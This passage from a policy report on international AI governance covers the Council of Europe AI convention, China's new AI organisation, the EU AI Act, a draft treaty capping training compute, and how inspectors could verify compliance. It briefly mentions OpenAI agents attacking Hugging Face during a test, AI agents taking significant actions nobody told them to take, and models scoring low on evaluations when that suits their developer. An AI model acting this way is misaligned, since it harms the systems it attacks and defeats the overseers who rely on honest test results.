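| Companies' commitments to the White House, 2023 | None | Public evidence for 53% of the items on average | Wang and colleagues |
| Seoul companies: publish safety frameworks | February 2025 | 12 of 20 by December 2025, most of them vague | METR, Stelling and colleagues |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | None | Withdrawn in February 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
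| White House accord: internal controls and outside audits | None | Too early to judge | Business Standard |
| AI Red Lines: an enforceable international agreement | End of 2026 | No negotiations | Global Call for AI Red Lines for the request |
| Pacing the Frontier: US support for tools to slow AI | None | A US-China dialogue, but no announced programme | Nolan for the request |
| 400 scientists: containment standards and an incident register | At once for developers, none for governments | No international body | CNA for the request |

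## Binding AI agreements, in force and proposed

The best-known AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, does not yet bind anyone. The Council, a 46-state organisation separate from the European Union, adopted it on 17 May 2024. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the convention covers AI systems from design to decommissioning, and countries outside Europe can join.

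### A treaty with one ratification

Parties to the convention must ensure that their public authorities use AI in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, give people whose rights an AI system has violated an effective way to complain, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. They also report to a Conference of the Parties, which can discuss how they are carrying out the convention but cannot punish them.

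Much of the convention's wording is loose. Parties must "seek to ensure that, as appropriate for the context", people know when they are dealing with an AI system. *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, an analysis by the London barristers at Doughty Street Chambers, finds that the language mostly encourages and promotes rather than creating precise rights. On Abbott and colleagues' scales, the convention would rate high for obligation and low for precision and delegation, like the Vienna ozone convention.

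The convention also has large exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so it is debatable whether the convention would have covered the attack.

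Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention may apply its rules to private companies directly or take other measures to the same end, according to The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show that Norway will apply the principles and obligations to companies, Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on its existing AI Act. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect.

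On 23 October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, after the European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward those three.

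Canada, Iceland, Moldova and Norway have signed both this convention and the September Call, which asks the world to explore new institutions, but they have not yet ratified the convention. If all four did, they and the EU would be enough to bring it into force. They would need only their own parliaments' approval, and could do this without the United States, China or a new UN institution.

*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives ordinary reasons for the delay, such as parliamentary votes and legal checks. It also relays an argument by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". A government gets credit for supporting a binding treaty as soon as it signs, much as it would with a joint letter, but most of the obligations apply only once it ratifies.

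### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has created its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Seven more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

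The agreement is almost certainly a treaty, because states signed it in writing to create an international organisation, which is hard to do without legal obligations. But the obligations the ministry describes concern the organisation, not AI developers. The ministry's summary lists aims such as promoting cooperation and keeping AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". It includes no duty to test a model, report an incident or limit a training run, and no date or condition for entry into force. Members presumably take on the usual duties of membership, such as helping to fund the organisation.

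A binding treaty can therefore set lower expectations for developers than the Paris AI declaration does. The organisation could adopt stricter rules later, as the atomic agency did, but it would need members with frontier developers. China is such a member, but the United States has not joined. Among this agreement's signatories, Kazakhstan also signed the September Call and Georgia also signed the Council of Europe's convention, so not every country has yet had to choose between the rival forums.

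### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is a regulation that applies directly in all 27 EU countries. It has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers that sell such models in the EU must document how the models work and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform, to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold. It must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

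Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act would therefore rate high for obligation and delegation and fairly high for precision, unlike any other text on frontier AI discussed so far.

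The Commission had held these powers for less than four months by late November 2026, too short a time for a contested case to finish. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance. Technical standards are coming slowly, and the first harmonised standard under the Act became official on 14 October 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's bulletin. The standard describes how makers of "high-risk" systems, a separate category that includes AI used in hiring, should manage quality. It is voluntary, but it has legal weight because, under the binding Act, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the matching requirements.

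The Act exempts military and national security uses and largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission would have struggled to use it to prevent July's attack.

### A draft treaty to stop frontier training

Researchers have proposed agreements that go much further. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of what chip-based controls could do, covers other proposals, including an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a "pause button" that would use training caps and a chip register.

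The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute's leaders argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all intellectual tasks, would kill everyone if built with today's methods. Few governments share this view, and the draft is much stricter than anything the signatories of the September Call have proposed. It is still useful because it spells out terms like "threshold" and "verification" in clauses that a diplomat could dispute.

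Its limits depend on how much computing a developer uses:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Report the code, data and planned computing first, then get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
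| Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ban starts at a tenth of the computing level at which the EU only adds duties. It would already have been strict when the draft came out. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit in mid-2025. They would prefer to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they limit computing instead.

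To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each party would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and open it to inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into bigger facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at low numerical precision, and a well-run cluster might achieve half of that, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> in total. At that speed, a legal, unmonitored cluster would reach the reporting threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week and the banned level of 10<sup>24</sup> in about two years.

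Inspection would get harder every year as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these improvements cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level. To keep the same level of protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two and less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider neither clearly feasible nor desirable.

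They therefore also propose banning research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, or help people train it outside monitored facilities. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. This is the most intrusive part of the draft, but without it, or some other way to slow algorithmic progress, the limits on computing would soon become ineffective.

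### Who would run it and punish violations

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council that governs the treaty. The Council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto a decision of the technical body that does the daily work. The head of that body could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

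Any party could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors. But the Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. The Soviet Union had the same protection under the Biological Weapons Convention, with the results described earlier.

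The draft would give the United States and China, the two countries most able to cheat, a legal way to keep inspectors out of the places where cheating is most likely. It partly makes up for this by stationing inspectors permanently at declared facilities. The two countries would also keep watching each other with satellites and spies, and a refusal to allow an inspection would itself be a warning.

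Countries outside the treaty would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, which would give them a reason to join, as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules did. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues do not say exactly how far countries could go. But the draft compares the danger of a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to a mass nuclear exchange, so a government could read it as permission for sabotage or even military force.

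### What inspectors could check

According to *An International Agreement*, data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, and intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. It is unclear whether they can find those with 1,000, and finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Some relevant information is already public, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, cites databases of chip owners and frontier data centres.

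New chips are easier to track than old ones, since only a few companies can make the most advanced processors and the special memory they need. Most of the processors come from Taiwan, which could not easily sign a treaty that China also signs. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

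Inspectors who find a data centre still do not know what its chips are doing. A company might be training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. Training usually requires much faster connections between chips, so inspectors could look at network traffic or insist on slower cables. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether they get the same results.

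*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for collecting some of this evidence. It would tap a cluster's network cables and process the traffic so that both sides could check it later, even if neither trusts the other's processors. The design is schematic and not a tested product. It also does not address undeclared computing, so a government could pass every check at its official data centres while training a forbidden model elsewhere.

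| What a treaty might limit | How others could check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellites, electricity use, sales records | Smaller clusters |
| New chips | Inspectors at a few factories | Chips already sold |
| Training in declared centres | Network records, rerunning some of the work | Immature methods |
| Dangerous abilities | Joint tests on the same model | A weak result may only mean a weak test |
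| Research on algorithms | Interviews and whistleblowers | Small teams with ordinary computers |

Inspectors who can test the model itself can confirm that it has an ability by watching the model use it, but they cannot prove that an ability is absent, because a better prompt or better tools might have brought it out. A developer that wanted a low score would also have some influence over how well its model performed.

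The technical papers mostly agree that the verification tools are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the international proposals depend on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade", such as meters on chips and mathematical proof that a training run followed the rules. *An International Agreement* relies on a 2024 estimate that secure on-chip monitoring would take two to five years to develop, and its commentary notes no significant progress since.

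Until then, inspectors would have to work on site, as they already do at nuclear facilities, where the International Atomic Energy Agency operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals. The draft also requires chips to be switched off if they can't be monitored well enough. If the United States and China adopted it tomorrow, they would probably have to choose between a very large inspection force and a great many idle chips.

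A more modest treaty could begin with steps that are already feasible, with governments declaring their largest data centres, telling each other about planned training runs and allowing some joint testing. In the formula *pF*, these steps would raise *p*, the chance of detection, for large violations but do little for small ones. That might be enough for now, because the largest training runs still need enormous data centres.

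### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest level for cyber abilities on its own scale. In the scale's 2025 version, this meant roughly that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had warned on 7 August that it could not rule out this level of ability, and on 3 September it began releasing the model to selected customers with restrictions on hacking.

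If the September Call had already existed, it would have obliged nobody to act, though a government could have cited it when asking OpenAI for information. OpenAI did not sign the Call, so it would have broken no promise by refusing to admit outside evaluators. Governments would have had no incident to report, because a company's finding about its own model is not an incident, and there was no institution to convene them.

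If OpenAI offers Astra in Europe, EU law requires it to notify the Commission and manage the model's risks, because training Astra almost certainly took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. These duties depend on the amount of computing used to train the model rather than its ability to hack, and the Commission would not have to call a meeting of other governments.

Now suppose that the United States belonged to a treaty with a simple notification clause. The company has three days to tell its government, the government has seven more to tell the treaty's secretariat, and the secretariat has another fourteen to convene the parties. These periods are invented, but the dates show how much depends on what starts the clock:

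| Latest date for each step | If the clock starts when the company cannot rule out the level | If it starts when the company confirms the level |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 August | 1 September |
| Company tells its government | 10 August | 4 September |
| Government tells the secretariat | 17 August | 11 September |
| Parties meet | 31 August | 25 September |

In the first case, governments meet three days before the release, which gives them a little time to warn hospitals and power companies. In the second, they meet three weeks after it. The earlier trigger is more useful but would produce more false alarms, since a cautious company can rarely rule anything out.

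The treaty could instead forbid a release until the parties have met. This would solve the timing problem, but it would also let other governments delay an American product. The US government would be much more likely to accept a treaty that only required it to inform the other parties.

OpenAI would probably be the first to dispute the threshold. It applied the "Critical" label when doing so had no consequences under international law. If applying it meant convening diplomats from dozens of countries, the company would have a reason to find that its next model fell just short. A treaty would therefore need its own definition and independent testers. People could still argue over how many systems count as "many", and whether to test the model with its safeguards on or off. Testing with safeguards on measures the product that customers get, while testing with them off shows what a thief could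 do with a stolen copy.

Governments and developers would have other objections. Washington might refuse to share the evidence because it would reveal which computer systems are vulnerable. Beijing might not trust a test that American experts designed, especially if they applied it to Chinese models. Developers of models that anyone can download would complain that a rule based on what a model can do without its safeguards treats them more harshly, although users can remove those safeguards.

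The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids most of this argument, since Astra's training would almost certainly have been illegal under it from the start. A limit on computing is easier to check because inspectors can estimate the amount in advance and agree on a number. But it is a cruder measure of danger, since two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in their ability to hack.

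The US government has begun to ask for some disclosure of AI incidents without a treaty. A law firm's bulletin reports that on 16 October three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. A week earlier, the White House had called on companies to disclose incidents immediately. A treaty could turn these requests into a duty to inform other countries as well, and American companies would already have practised most of the steps.

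### The companies' own proposal

Two leading developers have asked for a body with more power than the one in the September Call. In June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports. The week before, Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development would probably be good if it were possible.

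Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and requesting a body that does not exist commits them to little. The request would be more convincing if they published the clauses they would accept. Still, it weakens one argument against a treaty, that the industry would never tolerate outside control.

### The case against a treaty

Critics of a treaty can point to the Council of Europe's convention, which has one ratification after more than two years. In that time, developers released several generations of models. But negotiations can go much faster after a shock. The Chernobyl accident happened on 26 April 1986, and by the end of September a convention requiring states to notify each other of nuclear accidents was open for signature. It entered into force a month later. The convention required little beyond sharing information, so it is a good precedent for a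 notification clause but not for a ban on training. Scher and colleagues also propose building up in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

The loss of advantage is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI, forgo useful products, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They think this is worthwhile because even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at every task. A government that agrees and believes the treaty would work has a strong case for it, but one that puts the risk at a tenth of a percent, or expects China to cheat, will reach a different conclusion. The case for a notification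 treaty depends much less on these estimates, because a leading country would give up some secrecy but keep its lead.

A strict treaty could also concentrate power. Two governments would decide who may train a model, and officials would monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, control over superintelligence might end up with one to ten people at a private company. The warning is fair, but it compares their plan with one of the worst alternatives. Governments could also regulate companies at home, or give more countries a vote on the Council, which the draft allows but does not require. Developing countries that want an equal say at the UN are unlikely to welcome a treaty in which the two richest AI powers hold the only vetoes.

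Absent states are a problem for modest and ambitious treaties alike. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. On these figures, an agreement between the United States and China would gain far more time than either could gain alone, and a treaty without them would gain almost none. The draft relies on the two countries to bring in everyone else through access to chips and, if necessary, sanctions. It has no method for getting the two countries to join, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.
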